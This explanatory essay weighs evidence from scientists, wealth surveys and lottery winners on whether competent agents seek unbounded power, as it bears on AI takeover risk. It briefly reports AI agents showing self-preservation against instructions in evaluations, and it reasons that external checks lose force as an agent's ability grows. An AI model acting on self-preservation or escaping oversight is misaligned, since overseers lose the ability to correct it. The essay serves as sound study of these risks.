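# Competent people and organizations as evidence on whether competence brings unbounded power-seeking

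## The argument from competence to power-seeking, and what people can show about it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same means. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on a picture of the world to reach them. A person is an agent, a company is one in a looser sense, and an AI system may be one. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. Someone who hopes to cure a disease and someone who hopes to win a chess title have different final goals, but both have a use for money, health and well-placed friends. Steve Omohundro described the pattern for AI systems in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known version of the thesis in 2012. Much of the fear that advanced AI could take control away from humanity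 is based on this thesis.

The thesis covers more than machines, so people and organizations are relevant to it too. Many of them competently pursue long-horizon goals, which take many dependent steps over a long time. A scientist, for example, may spend thirty years on one problem. Most such people never try to take over a town, let alone a country. Some writers on AI count this as evidence that competence alone does not lead to seeking ever more power. Others think it mainly reflects people's circumstances, since they are surrounded by others about as able as themselves. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, debated the example of scientists, and Katja Grace, an AI researcher, discussed the example of corporations.

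### From usefulness to power-seeking

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through money, office, force, information or influence over others. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The argument begins with the observation that power helps with most goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to keep itself running. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, imagine a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would still be useful to it for hiring research assistants or paying for computers that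 search for proofs.

The next step is that a capable agent will notice this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, includes this condition in his definition of the systems at issue. They make plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining and keeping power would bring them. Few further steps are needed to conclude that capable agents will, by default, seek power. Since more power usually helps more, the argument gives no obvious point at which they would stop. The version that frightens people is unbounded power-seeking, which doesn't stop at any level while more power is available.

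Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave one mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and studied simplified worlds made of states and moves between them. Suppose an agent can either enter a room with several places to go or switch itself off for good. Being off is one state with no way out. If rewards are assigned to the states at random, the best state is more likely to be in the room, so for most assignments the agent does better to stay on. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, argues that the theorem adds little to the everyday thought that it is better to have options.

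Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the question more generally. It defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra range extends in every direction, as it might with a general-purpose resource like money, the agent will almost surely choose it. Real choices rarely fit these cases. Taking a post in the capital, for example, opens some possibilities and closes others, so this definition may not rank the options by power. Tarsney concludes that the thesis holds a "grain of truth". It predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and rather little about agents in a world like the present one, where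 pursuing power is risky and requires a person to give up, among other things, a quiet private life.

Tarsney's definition also allows people to have power without taking any from others. If friends ordering a pizza are each so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any of the others proposed, then each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and will not give way. Among the human cases, a researcher who acquires a better laboratory gains power without necessarily disempowering anyone.

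None of this settles what real AI systems will do, and direct tests are still modest in scope. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave AI agents realistic, low-stakes computer tasks and found behaviour of the kind the thesis predicts, such as self-preservation against instructions, in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1%). In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tracked the share of such responses in one small model across successive stages of training. The share rose from 25.0% to 38.2% in a stage that taught the model which answers people prefer. In the next stage, which trained it on tasks with checkable answers, the share peaked at 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%. Small misdeeds and test answers are very different from a bid for control, and we can't tell from them whether a far more able system would limit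 its pursuit of power. People at least provide a long record of capable agents with real opportunities to seek power.

### Three claims inside one thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the first claim gives weak support to the second. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the two claims and adds a further one that the argument for catastrophe needs.

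Goal realization is the claim that some things, including power, would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

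Thorstad argues that the step from goal realization to goal pursuit fails because agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and might sometimes compromise on these values but would not abandon them for a large gain. The step from goal pursuit to catastrophic goal pursuit is even larger. Nearly everyone likes to be paid, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad attributes this only partly to the poor odds of success, and thinks most people would find world domination rather unappealing even if it were offered to them.

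A defender could answer that a person's scruples are a lucky accident and that most possible sets of values would include none. Thorstad also replies to this, using the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, one that favours robbery. But a person with an ordinary upbringing did not come close to having the swapped values, and listing the many crimes one could commit against the old lady does not make any of them more likely. Bales and colleagues raise a related worry about AI, that the matter depends on which goals future systems actually have, and those may not be typical of goals in general.

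Evidence from people is more useful for some of the three claims than for others. Goal realization hardly needs it. A commenter on *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answered Crawford's doubts by saying that people with goals do seek money and collaborators. That is true, but few sceptics deny it. Observing people helps most with goal pursuit, because we can see whether capable people with distant goals seek power, how much they seek, and when they stop. For catastrophic goal pursuit, the human record can only test a scaled-down version of the claim, namely whether the pursuit of power keeps increasing as ability and opportunity grow, or levels off. Very few people have ever been near taking over the world. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some historical figures came close,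 but so few conquerors are a poor sample of competent people.

If many highly competent people and organizations stop well short of the power they could have, then competence alone does not bring unbounded power-seeking, and the argument needs a further premise about motives or circumstances. But this evidence would not show that a competent AI agent will stop, since it might lack whatever stops people. A finding about most people also would not settle what the exceptions do. Amodei rejects the view that training inevitably produces power-seeking AI, but he sees a warning in human upbringing, since nearly everyone is taught not to harm others and some fraction cause severe harm anyway.

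### What might be holding people back

Crawford and Carlsmith interpret similar human behaviour differently. Crawford observes that when people betray those they are supposed to serve, the result is usually a politician taking bribes, a doctor prescribing an unnecessary procedure or a lawyer padding the bill, and nobody takes over the world. Carlsmith grants that people often seem uninterested in power but attributes much of this to their circumstances. They are about as capable as their peers, law and social pressure constrain them, and many routes to power would violate ethical limits that they treat as important in themselves. When power is easy to get, Carlsmith expects almost everyone to take some. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

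The cheque is a thought experiment, and Carlsmith offers no survey to back it. But it does show that the fact that people rarely grab power is hard to interpret, because at least three kinds of restraint could explain it.

Satiation is the point at which more of something, such as money or influence, adds little or nothing to what an agent wants. An internalized norm is a rule that a person follows even when nobody is watching and breaking it would benefit them. An external check is anything outside the agent that blocks or punishes a grab for power, such as the law, rivals, voters or owners. Thorstad's bank robbery example is designed to isolate internalized norms. The money would be useful, so satiation can't explain why someone would refuse to rob the bank, and they are guaranteed to get away with it, so fear of the police can't explain it either.

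Tarsney leaves open how an agent would choose when its chance of success is limited, when failure is expensive, or when it has an aversion to power-seeking as such. A simple inequality keeps these considerations in view together. It is a bookkeeping device made up here for comparing cases, not a model taken from any of the authors above, and its numbers are in arbitrary units. An agent grabs for power when

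p × B > c + (1 − p) × F + n

Here p is the chance that the grab succeeds, B is what the extra power would be worth to the agent, and c is the effort required. F is the penalty for failure, which is multiplied by (1 − p) because the agent suffers it only if the grab fails. Finally, n is how bad it is for the agent to break its own norms, and it applies whether or not the grab succeeds.

Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of success. It values the prize at 100 and counts the effort as a loss of 5, failure as a loss of 20 and breaking its norms as a loss of 10. The left side is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the right side is 5 + 0.9 × 20 + 10 = 33. The agent therefore holds back, and an observer might well think it is modest by character. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

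| Agent | p | B | c | F | n | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor odds | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 33 | holds back |
| Near-certain success | 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 99 | 15.2 | acts |
| Near-certain success, satiated | 0.99 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 9.9 | 15.2 | holds back |
| Near-certain success, strong norms | 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 99 | 105.2 | holds back |
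| Near-certain success, satiated, no norms | 0.99 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 9.9 | 5.2 | acts |

The agent's wants and scruples are the same in the top two rows, and only its odds of success differ. The threat of punishment accounts for 18 of the 33 units that hold the agent back at p = 0.1, but only 0.2 of 15.2 at p = 0.99. External checks work by lowering p, raising c or attaching a penalty to failure, so they weaken as ability grows. An agent that can beat the police and outmanoeuvre its rivals with little effort escapes all three. Satiation and norms need not weaken, because B and n do not depend on the odds.

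Rearranging the condition shows that the agent acts once p exceeds (c + F + n) / (B + F), which is 35/120, or about 0.29, for the starting numbers. A heavier penalty F raises that threshold, but it stays below 1 as long as the prize B is worth more than the effort c and the guilt n together. If c + n is at least as large as B, no chance of success is enough, whatever the penalty. So punishment can make an agent wait for better odds, while satiation and norms can remove the temptation at any odds.

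The chance p that a grab for power succeeds depends on a person's ability relative to whoever checks them. A clever lawyer among clever lawyers, judges and auditors does not have a high p. This restates Carlsmith's remark about peers, and it means that if everyone becomes more competent, p may not change.

The bottom row of the table shows that an agent with almost everything it wants will still seek a little more if doing so takes almost no effort or resources and none of its own rules forbids it. Crawford discusses Bostrom's example of an AI system that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps acquiring resources to recount them, because each check makes it slightly more certain and it has nothing better to do. Crawford responds that nobody has an economic reason to build such a system, since useful systems will have to weigh returns against the resources they use. This is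 a reasonable point about incentives, and it amounts to saying that c should never be zero. It seldom is for people, because getting more takes time and attention away from family or sleep, so a small remaining desire for more is usually not enough to make them pursue it.

Carlsmith's cheque fits the same scheme. For the person crossing the street, p is close to 1 and c, F and n are close to 0, so any positive B is enough reason to cross. The founder of a company has a low chance of success and must work for years for the same billion. If most people would pick up the cheque, they want more wealth than they have, and their failure to found companies is weak evidence of contentment. A second billion might still tempt them much less.

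The inequality simplifies several of the human cases by describing a single grab for power, whereas much power comes from small legal steps such as a promotion, an acquisition, or a seat on another board. Each step has decent odds of success and breaks no significant norm. A person or firm can gain a lot of power this way without ever facing a choice that would trouble their conscience or involve the police, and may then hold a position from which a larger grab looks feasible.

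### Two cautions about the evidence

Competence is usually measured by success within the rules. A scientist's standing depends on results that colleagues accept, an executive's on audited profits, and a candidate's on lawfully counted votes. Skill at these things is only loosely related to skill at succeeding outside the rules. A brilliant chemist may never have tried to seize political power because she wouldn't know how, and restraint that comes from a low chance of success reveals little about what she would do with better odds. These measures also miss people who are good at operating outside the rules, because their successes aren't counted if they go undetected. Evidence from within an institution is therefore strongest when a competent person clearly had the means to take more power and knew it.

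The other difficulty is that people in high positions are a selected group, and selection can bias the evidence in either direction. Long contests for promotion or office favour people who want power more than most, so presidents and chief executives may make competent people seem more power-seeking than they are. But the boards and parties that fill these positions also screen out candidates who seem likely to take over the whole organization, which would make those who are chosen seem less power-seeking than equally able people at large. A comparison between people at the top and everyone else therefore mixes the effects of ability, ambition and screening. The problem is smaller when the same person gains or loses an opportunity while their character stays roughly constant, as when a leader reaches the legal end of a term, though even that leader had to win the office first.

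## Scientists and what they seek besides results

Selection for ambition is less of a problem with scientists than with presidents, because a person can build a scientific career without wanting to run anything. Scientists also do some of the longest and hardest work there is. If competence at such work brought a strong drive for power, scientists should show some sign of it.

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in written conversations on how dangerous advanced AI would be. When the transcripts came out, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarize them by naming his main idea. He explained that what he talks about depends heavily on where the other person gets stuck, which varies from person to person.

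### Skill at science and skill at taking power

In the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things humans evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky said this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed. Ngo then said that evolution had optimized human brains very little for doing science. In a later summary, he added that it had optimized them well for seeking power, partly because social life rewarded those who sought it. On this argument, it should be much easier to build an AI that does science at Einstein's level than one equally good at taking over the world.

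Yudkowsky replied that he broadly agreed with the literal claim. But he thought that anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far the science could go without the other ability. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, saying that a system that learns to drive red cars very well is already close to one that can drive blue ones, even if it has never encountered a blue car.

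The two then discussed what science requires. Ngo thought mathematics was much closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, since a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals too, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Science adds hypotheses about the real world, and often experiments. Yudkowsky counted designing an experiment as planning, because the scientist searches for a set-up whose outcome will depend on which hypothesis is true. Ngo replied that good science requires far less influence on the world than a chief executive needs. Yudkowsky thought the amount of influence mattered less than the mental abilities needed to have any at all.

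People can build nuclear power plants, though none of our ancestors had more children because they could build one. Yudkowsky explained this by saying that natural selection for chipping flint handaxes and scheming against rivals also favoured the genes that make nuclear engineering possible. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that evolution had shaped human goal-seeking for a different environment, and that such goal-seeking works in a new environment only if people can reflect on it or the two environments are strongly alike. Yudkowsky called this false and said that goal-seeking carried over because the pattern underneath it is simple.

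The history of engineering supports Yudkowsky on skills, but it is much weaker evidence about motives. A chemist who can plan a year of experiments might be able to plan a coup and still have no wish to. Similarly, the red-car driver in Yudkowsky's example becomes dangerous only if something directs it to blue cars. So the skills needed for science and for gaining power could be mostly the same, even if scientists rarely use them to pursue power.

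Human scientists are also an awkward test of Ngo's claim, because their brains evolved among rivals. Ngo's real subject was AI systems that do research, which get their motives in another way. If Ngo is right, a mind shaped only by science would care less about power than human scientists do, so it is mildly reassuring if even human scientists want little power. Yudkowsky could explain this by saying that they lack the means to gain it. He suspected that changing the world's course would take someone noticeably better at engineering than any human, and gave this as his reason for not simply gathering the smartest people alive to do it.

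### The example of von Neumann

Ngo asked why people's goals, moral constraints and styles of reasoning vary so much between cultures if goal-seeking is such a robust pattern. Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things" and that some of their oddities begin to fade near Einstein's level. He described the mathematician John von Neumann as "a fairly reflective fellow" who had helped to generalize the theory of utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent wants them. He added that von Neumann was not a specialist who spent all his intelligence on mathematics and science and never formed an opinion about politics. Ngo answered that if agents of roughly human ability have so many oddities, they are more likely than Yudkowsky expected.

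A reader of the transcript doubted that von Neumann lived with a utility function in mind. He overate and grew fatter throughout his life, yet was terrified of death when it came. He reportedly wrecked a car about once a year, and one Princeton intersection was nicknamed "Von Neumann corner" for his accidents there. He liked to sing while driving and turned the wheel in time with the music. Another reader defended the overeating as a possible trade-off for someone who cared most about advancing science while his brain still worked well, but conceded that driving with a serious risk of lasting harm suggests a person isn't trying very hard to optimize a distant goal.

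Instrumental convergence predicts that almost any agent will protect its survival, but von Neumann, despite his exceptional ability, didn't take the easy step of driving more carefully. Yudkowsky's view allows for such lapses, since he had said earlier that humans contain only "fragments of consequentialism", meaning bits of machinery that pick actions for their results. Still, von Neumann's case is a reason not to assume that very able people pursue everything that would be useful to them.

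Von Neumann gained political influence and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission in his last years. The government appointed him, and he made no attempt to replace that government. He may not have wanted to, or he may have seen that a mathematician had no chance of doing so, and we can't tell which from one life. Evidence on larger groups of scientists is more helpful because it includes choices between money and other things they value.

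### Pay and the freedom to publish

In his 2004 paper "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?", the economist Scott Stern asked whether researchers accept lower wages from firms that let them take part in open science. Comparing the salaries of different people could give the wrong answer, because firms that encourage science may also hire better scientists. Suppose an outstanding biologist could earn 100 at a secretive firm or 90 at one that allows publishing, while an average biologist could earn 70 at the secretive firm or 60 at the open one. If the outstanding biologist joins the open firm and the average one joins the secretive firm, the open firm appears to pay 20 more, even though either biologist would earn 10 less there.

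Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received, since many receive several before accepting one. He found that jobs with more room for science paid less. The result held when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

Stern's comparison showed what employers offered, and later research examined scientists' own preferences. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that were identical except in how much publishing they allowed. The difference between a scientist's answers is the price he or she puts on publishing. These prices varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

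*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) reports a similar split in a survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to enter industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates asked a higher price if they wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society, and a lower one if they cared more about money.

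Scientists who considered themselves very able, and those from top-tier institutions, also put a higher price on publishing. This finding bears most directly on competence. If ability mainly made people better at seeing the uses of money, we might expect the most able scientists to give up publishing for the least money. They did still care about money. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), an earlier version of the work, reports that more able scientists expected higher wages whether or not they could publish. All these prices come from answers about hypothetical jobs, and people may be willing to give up more pay in a questionnaire than when choosing a real job.

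Publishing can also be a route to power. The life scientists' reasons for publishing included advancing science, recognition, better-paid jobs and funding for later work. A well-known researcher has influence over students, appointments and the direction of a field, so someone who accepts a lower salary to publish may be exchanging one kind of power for another. But a reputation in cell biology is useful mostly within that field. An agent that wanted power in general would be unlikely to choose it over money, which is useful for nearly everything, unless it expected to turn the reputation into something more flexible later. Some of these scientists did expect publishing to lead to better-paid jobs.

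Others may want recognition for its own sake. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that people have an innate "approval reward" for doing what those they admire would approve of, and the respect of colleagues seems a natural example. Such a desire can keep someone working for decades without leading them to seek money or office.

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities. Some of the people most interested in resources therefore leave academia, so a study of professors alone would miss them.

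### Grants that lead to more grants

Those who stay in research can still accumulate a great deal of funding. About 10% of the project-grant money from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, goes to the top 1% of researchers, according to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods*. A few very ambitious people could produce this pattern by chasing every grant. It could also arise without unusual ambition if success attracts money. To separate the two explanations, we need to compare similar researchers who had different luck.

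In a study published in 2018, Thijs Bol and colleagues found such a group in the Netherlands. The Dutch national research funder interviews and scores applicants for the Veni, its award for young scientists. It then ranks them and gives the award only to those above a strict cutoff, according to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so later differences between them should mostly be due to the award.

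Winners just above the threshold went on to collect more than twice as much funding as applicants just below it. *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a University of Amsterdam release about the study, also reports that at the start of 2018, narrow winners from the rounds of 2000 to 2008 were 50% more likely to be professors than those who had narrowly missed out. Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel used the same kind of cut-off in *Up or out?*, a separate study of Dutch research grants, and also found that a grant made a successful scientific career more likely.

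A greater appetite for resources can't easily explain the gap, because there is no reason for appetite to jump at the threshold. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap to winners having more resources to spend on applying for further money, and to losers no longer competing. The winners' behaviour is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since they use one grant to help get the next. The losers are harder to reconcile with the idea that able people pursue resources relentlessly, because they were about as able as the winners and some of them gave up. They may have thought their chances were now poor, or found something they would rather do, so their withdrawal doesn't show that they had all the money they wanted.

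*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found, using British data, that early grants led to more research income later but to no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. Women who won grants did gain more citations and influence than women who did not. Funders could produce the growth in income by treating a past award as evidence of merit, so it need not mean that researchers collect money for its own sake. In the Amsterdam release, Bol asks whether funders should keep treating past awards this way.

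We therefore need to distinguish resources that follow success from resources that someone seeks as a goal. A scientist who wanted money only for the research would stop applying for grants once the research had all it could use, though that could be a very large amount in a field that needs particle accelerators. A scientist who wanted money as a final goal would keep applying, and might abandon the research if another activity paid better. Grant totals don't show which kind a scientist is, because they don't include money the scientist would have turned down.

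### Rules under pressure

Misconduct is more direct evidence about restraint, since a scientist who invents data has decided that success is worth breaking a central rule of the profession. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. The survey invited researchers of every rank and field at 22 universities and university medical centres, and 6,813 completed it.

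The survey used randomized response for its questions about inventing data (fabrication) and distorting it (falsification). This method adds chance to the answers so that nobody can tell what a particular person did. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads, and answers honestly on tails. If 52% say "yes", about 50 of those percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 2 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true rate is about 4%.

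The survey estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. Lesser faults were far more common. Asked how often they engaged in eleven questionable practices, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), 51.3% answered 5 or more for at least one. The most common were not submitting valid negative results for publication (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17%).

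Other surveys give different rates. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, analysed 7,291 responses and found that only 0.2–0.3% admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. In three meta-analyses cited in *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, 2–3% of respondents admitted to such misconduct and 14–30% reported seeing colleagues commit it. The second range is higher partly because one offender can have many witnesses. The Dutch figure may be relatively high because randomized response encourages honesty. However, only 21.2% of those invited took part at the institutions where the team could calculate a response rate, and we don't know how the others would have answered.

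Few of the common faults amount to seeking power. A researcher who doesn't publish a failed experiment may gain a tidier record but takes nothing from a rival. Unfairly reviewing colleagues or their papers and grant applications comes closer, because a reviewer has power over competitors, but only 0.8% said they did this frequently. That question was asked without the protection of randomized response, so the true figure could be higher. *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding* (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) points out that nearly all such surveys concern the conduct of research and hardly any examine the competition for money, where a strong desire for resources might be more visible.

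The Dutch survey also covered possible influences on behaviour. The table gives the odds ratio for a rise of one standard deviation on each scale. A ratio below 1 means the behaviour was less common among people who scored higher.

| Influence | Behaviour | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific norms | Fabrication or falsification | 0.79 | 0.63–1.00 |
| Expectation that reviewers would detect questionable practices | Fabrication or falsification | 0.62 | 0.44–0.88 |
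| Pressure to publish | At least one frequent questionable practice | 1.22 | 1.14–1.30 |

If 8% of a group committed misconduct, a ratio of 0.79 would correspond to a rate of about 6.4% and a ratio of 0.62 to about 5%. The external check has a somewhat stronger association with honesty than the internalized norm, although the intervals overlap. A one-time survey can't establish causes, and cheating may lead people to believe that reviewers notice little. But if fear of detection restrains some researchers, it will restrain those skilled enough to fool reviewers less.

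Fear of detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On average, respondents rated the chance that questionable practices would be noticed at 4.3 out of 7 for reviewers and 3.6 for collaborators. Even so, the estimates imply that more than nine in ten had neither fabricated nor falsified data in three years. Many no doubt had honest results that were good enough, so they faced little temptation. Others probably refrained because they thought it was wrong, since respondents' average agreement with scientific norms was 6.1 out of 7.

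Frequent rule-bending was also more likely among PhD candidates and junior researchers than among their seniors. If scientists lost their scruples as they gained power, professors should have been the worst offenders. They did worse on one item, neglecting junior colleagues: 17.0% of associate and full professors admitted to it, compared with 12.9% of the most junior group, who have fewer junior colleagues. Postdocs and assistant professors reported more pressure over publishing and funding than professors did, and professors usually have more secure jobs. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. They found that many had engaged in questionable practices but few did so systematically. This looks more like occasional corner-cutting than a policy of gaining every possible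 advantage.

### What institutions provide

Curiosity and the desire for standing can sustain long and difficult work, and neither requires unlimited power. A scientist can satisfy much of their curiosity with one laboratory and gain standing by impressing a few hundred colleagues. Many scientists still seek more money and influence than they have, which supports a modest version of the claim that capable agents pursue power. But there is little sign that this pursuit keeps growing with scientific ability.

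Institutions make this modesty easier. A university or company provides a salary, equipment and legal protection, and a funder pays for particular projects for a limited time. A scientist without this support would have to find money and defend the work against interference, and might then look much more interested in power. Institutions also set limits, because researchers who spend a grant on something else or invent results can lose the position their work depends on. Scientists are therefore evidence mainly about capable people whose main needs are already met and who would risk their work by grabbing for more.

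## How much wealth and influence people want

Scientists are unusual, and a salary and a laboratory already cover much of what they need. If people in general have limited wants, a capable person will at some point stop seeking more wealth or influence even when it is available. Economics textbooks usually teach that wants are unlimited. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno found little evidence for this and decided to ask people directly.

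### Choosing a prize

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and considered how much money they would want in it. The researchers worried that people might name modest sums only because they pictured the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune might require. So they asked each person to choose one of several hypothetical lotteries, all with the same chance of winning. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the previous one. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

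This design removes the effort c and the penalty F from the first section's inequality and makes the chance p the same for every prize, so anyone with even a slight use for more money should choose $100 billion. Only 8% to 39% of people did, depending on the country. In most countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less.

*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that most people chose prizes around a peak between $1 million and $10 million, very few chose $1 billion, and a second group chose $100 billion. Most people seem to have had a rough sum in mind, while the second group took the largest prize on offer.

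Younger people and city dwellers were more likely to choose the top prize. So were people in countries that put the group before the individual or that accept more inequality. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that few people in China chose it, although China fits both descriptions. Gender, class, education and political ideology made no difference. If competence made people want more, we might expect better-educated people to choose the top prize more often, but education is a crude measure of competence.

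People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems, though most would still spend it on themselves. Someone who wants a house and a secure retirement runs out of uses for money fairly soon, whereas someone who wants to end a disease everywhere could spend the whole $100 billion. So whether an agent stops wanting more resources depends a great deal on its final goal, and a generous goal can require more than a selfish one. In this survey, however, the people who chose $100 billion cared no more about other people's welfare than the rest did, and they placed more importance on their own interests.

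Many people think a very large fortune would make them less happy than a smaller one. In *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel asked 1,504 people across five studies to imagine lottery wins of different sizes. Expected happiness was highest at a win of roughly £10 million and fell for larger wins.

These answers are limited evidence for two reasons. People asked about an ideal life may name what they would need, but might still accept far more if somebody gave it to them. The typical ceiling of $1 million or $10 million is also much more than most people own, so it can't be what stops them from seeking more now.

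### Whether wants grow with income

People may also raise the limit on what they want as they get near it. After the survey appeared, some economists cited work by Richard Easterlin, who had used American data from 1975 to 1991. Respondents said which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, so people keep wanting about two more of the goods than they have.

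In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain objects that this work relied on selected parts of the data, such as one age group in one year, and sometimes used education in place of income. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. About a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and those with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

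The list produces some of this result, because a person who already has nine of the ten goods can want only one more from it, even if they also want things that aren't listed. The survey also asked more general questions, and only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for wealth seems to respond to circumstances.

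Bain reports that economics journals have resisted the reanalysis, and that one editor rejected it, remarking that very few economists believe people are literally insatiable. If the editor is right, the disagreement is smaller than it appears from textbooks. Most economists may assume only that people would generally like somewhat more than they have, and these findings don't contradict that. Comparing richer people with poorer ones also can't show how a person changes after becoming rich.

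### What lottery winners do

Lotteries can show how much wealth people want, because the winners became richer by luck and not through ambition. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish players and compared people whose winnings differed only by chance. Many of the players held savings accounts that awarded prizes instead of interest. About half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s, so these players were more typical of the population than keen gamblers would be.

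Winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor, or about $140,000, was worth almost six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. It lowered yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average, shortened the working week by 1.3 hours, and reduced the share of winners in work by about two percentage points. Winners were no more likely to change their employer or occupation.

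Most winners kept working and took a little more free time, as we would expect if extra money became somewhat less valuable to them but was still worth having. If they had wanted no more money, many more would have stopped working, although six years' income isn't enough for most people to retire on. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that larger prizes had disproportionately large effects, but fewer than 1,500 prizes exceeded a million kronor. People also work for companionship, interest and status, so winners who kept their jobs may not have done so for the money.

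Someone determined to accumulate wealth would use a prize to make more money. Winning a million kronor lowered the Swedish winners' self-employment income by 7.7% of the average, so they did not do this by building businesses. However, several earlier studies found that windfalls make people more likely to become self-employed.

American lottery winners reduced their earnings more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to follow winners of US state lotteries. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less and spent about 60 cents more, with lower taxes making up the difference. Households in the top quarter of incomes reduced their yearly earnings by $3.10 for every $100 of extra wealth, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter.

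Part of that gap may arise because high earners lose more pay for each hour they take off. But the top quarter also put working less ahead of spending more, while the bottom quarter did the reverse. If income even roughly reflects competence, the more competent winners weren't the most determined to keep accumulating wealth.

Swedes who won $140,000 worked less, even though they were still far below the $1 million to $10 million that many people chose in the survey. They still wanted more money, but some of it was no longer worth the hours it took to earn. For most people, then, the time it takes to earn money seems to limit how much they pursue long before they have all they want.

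### Happiness and income

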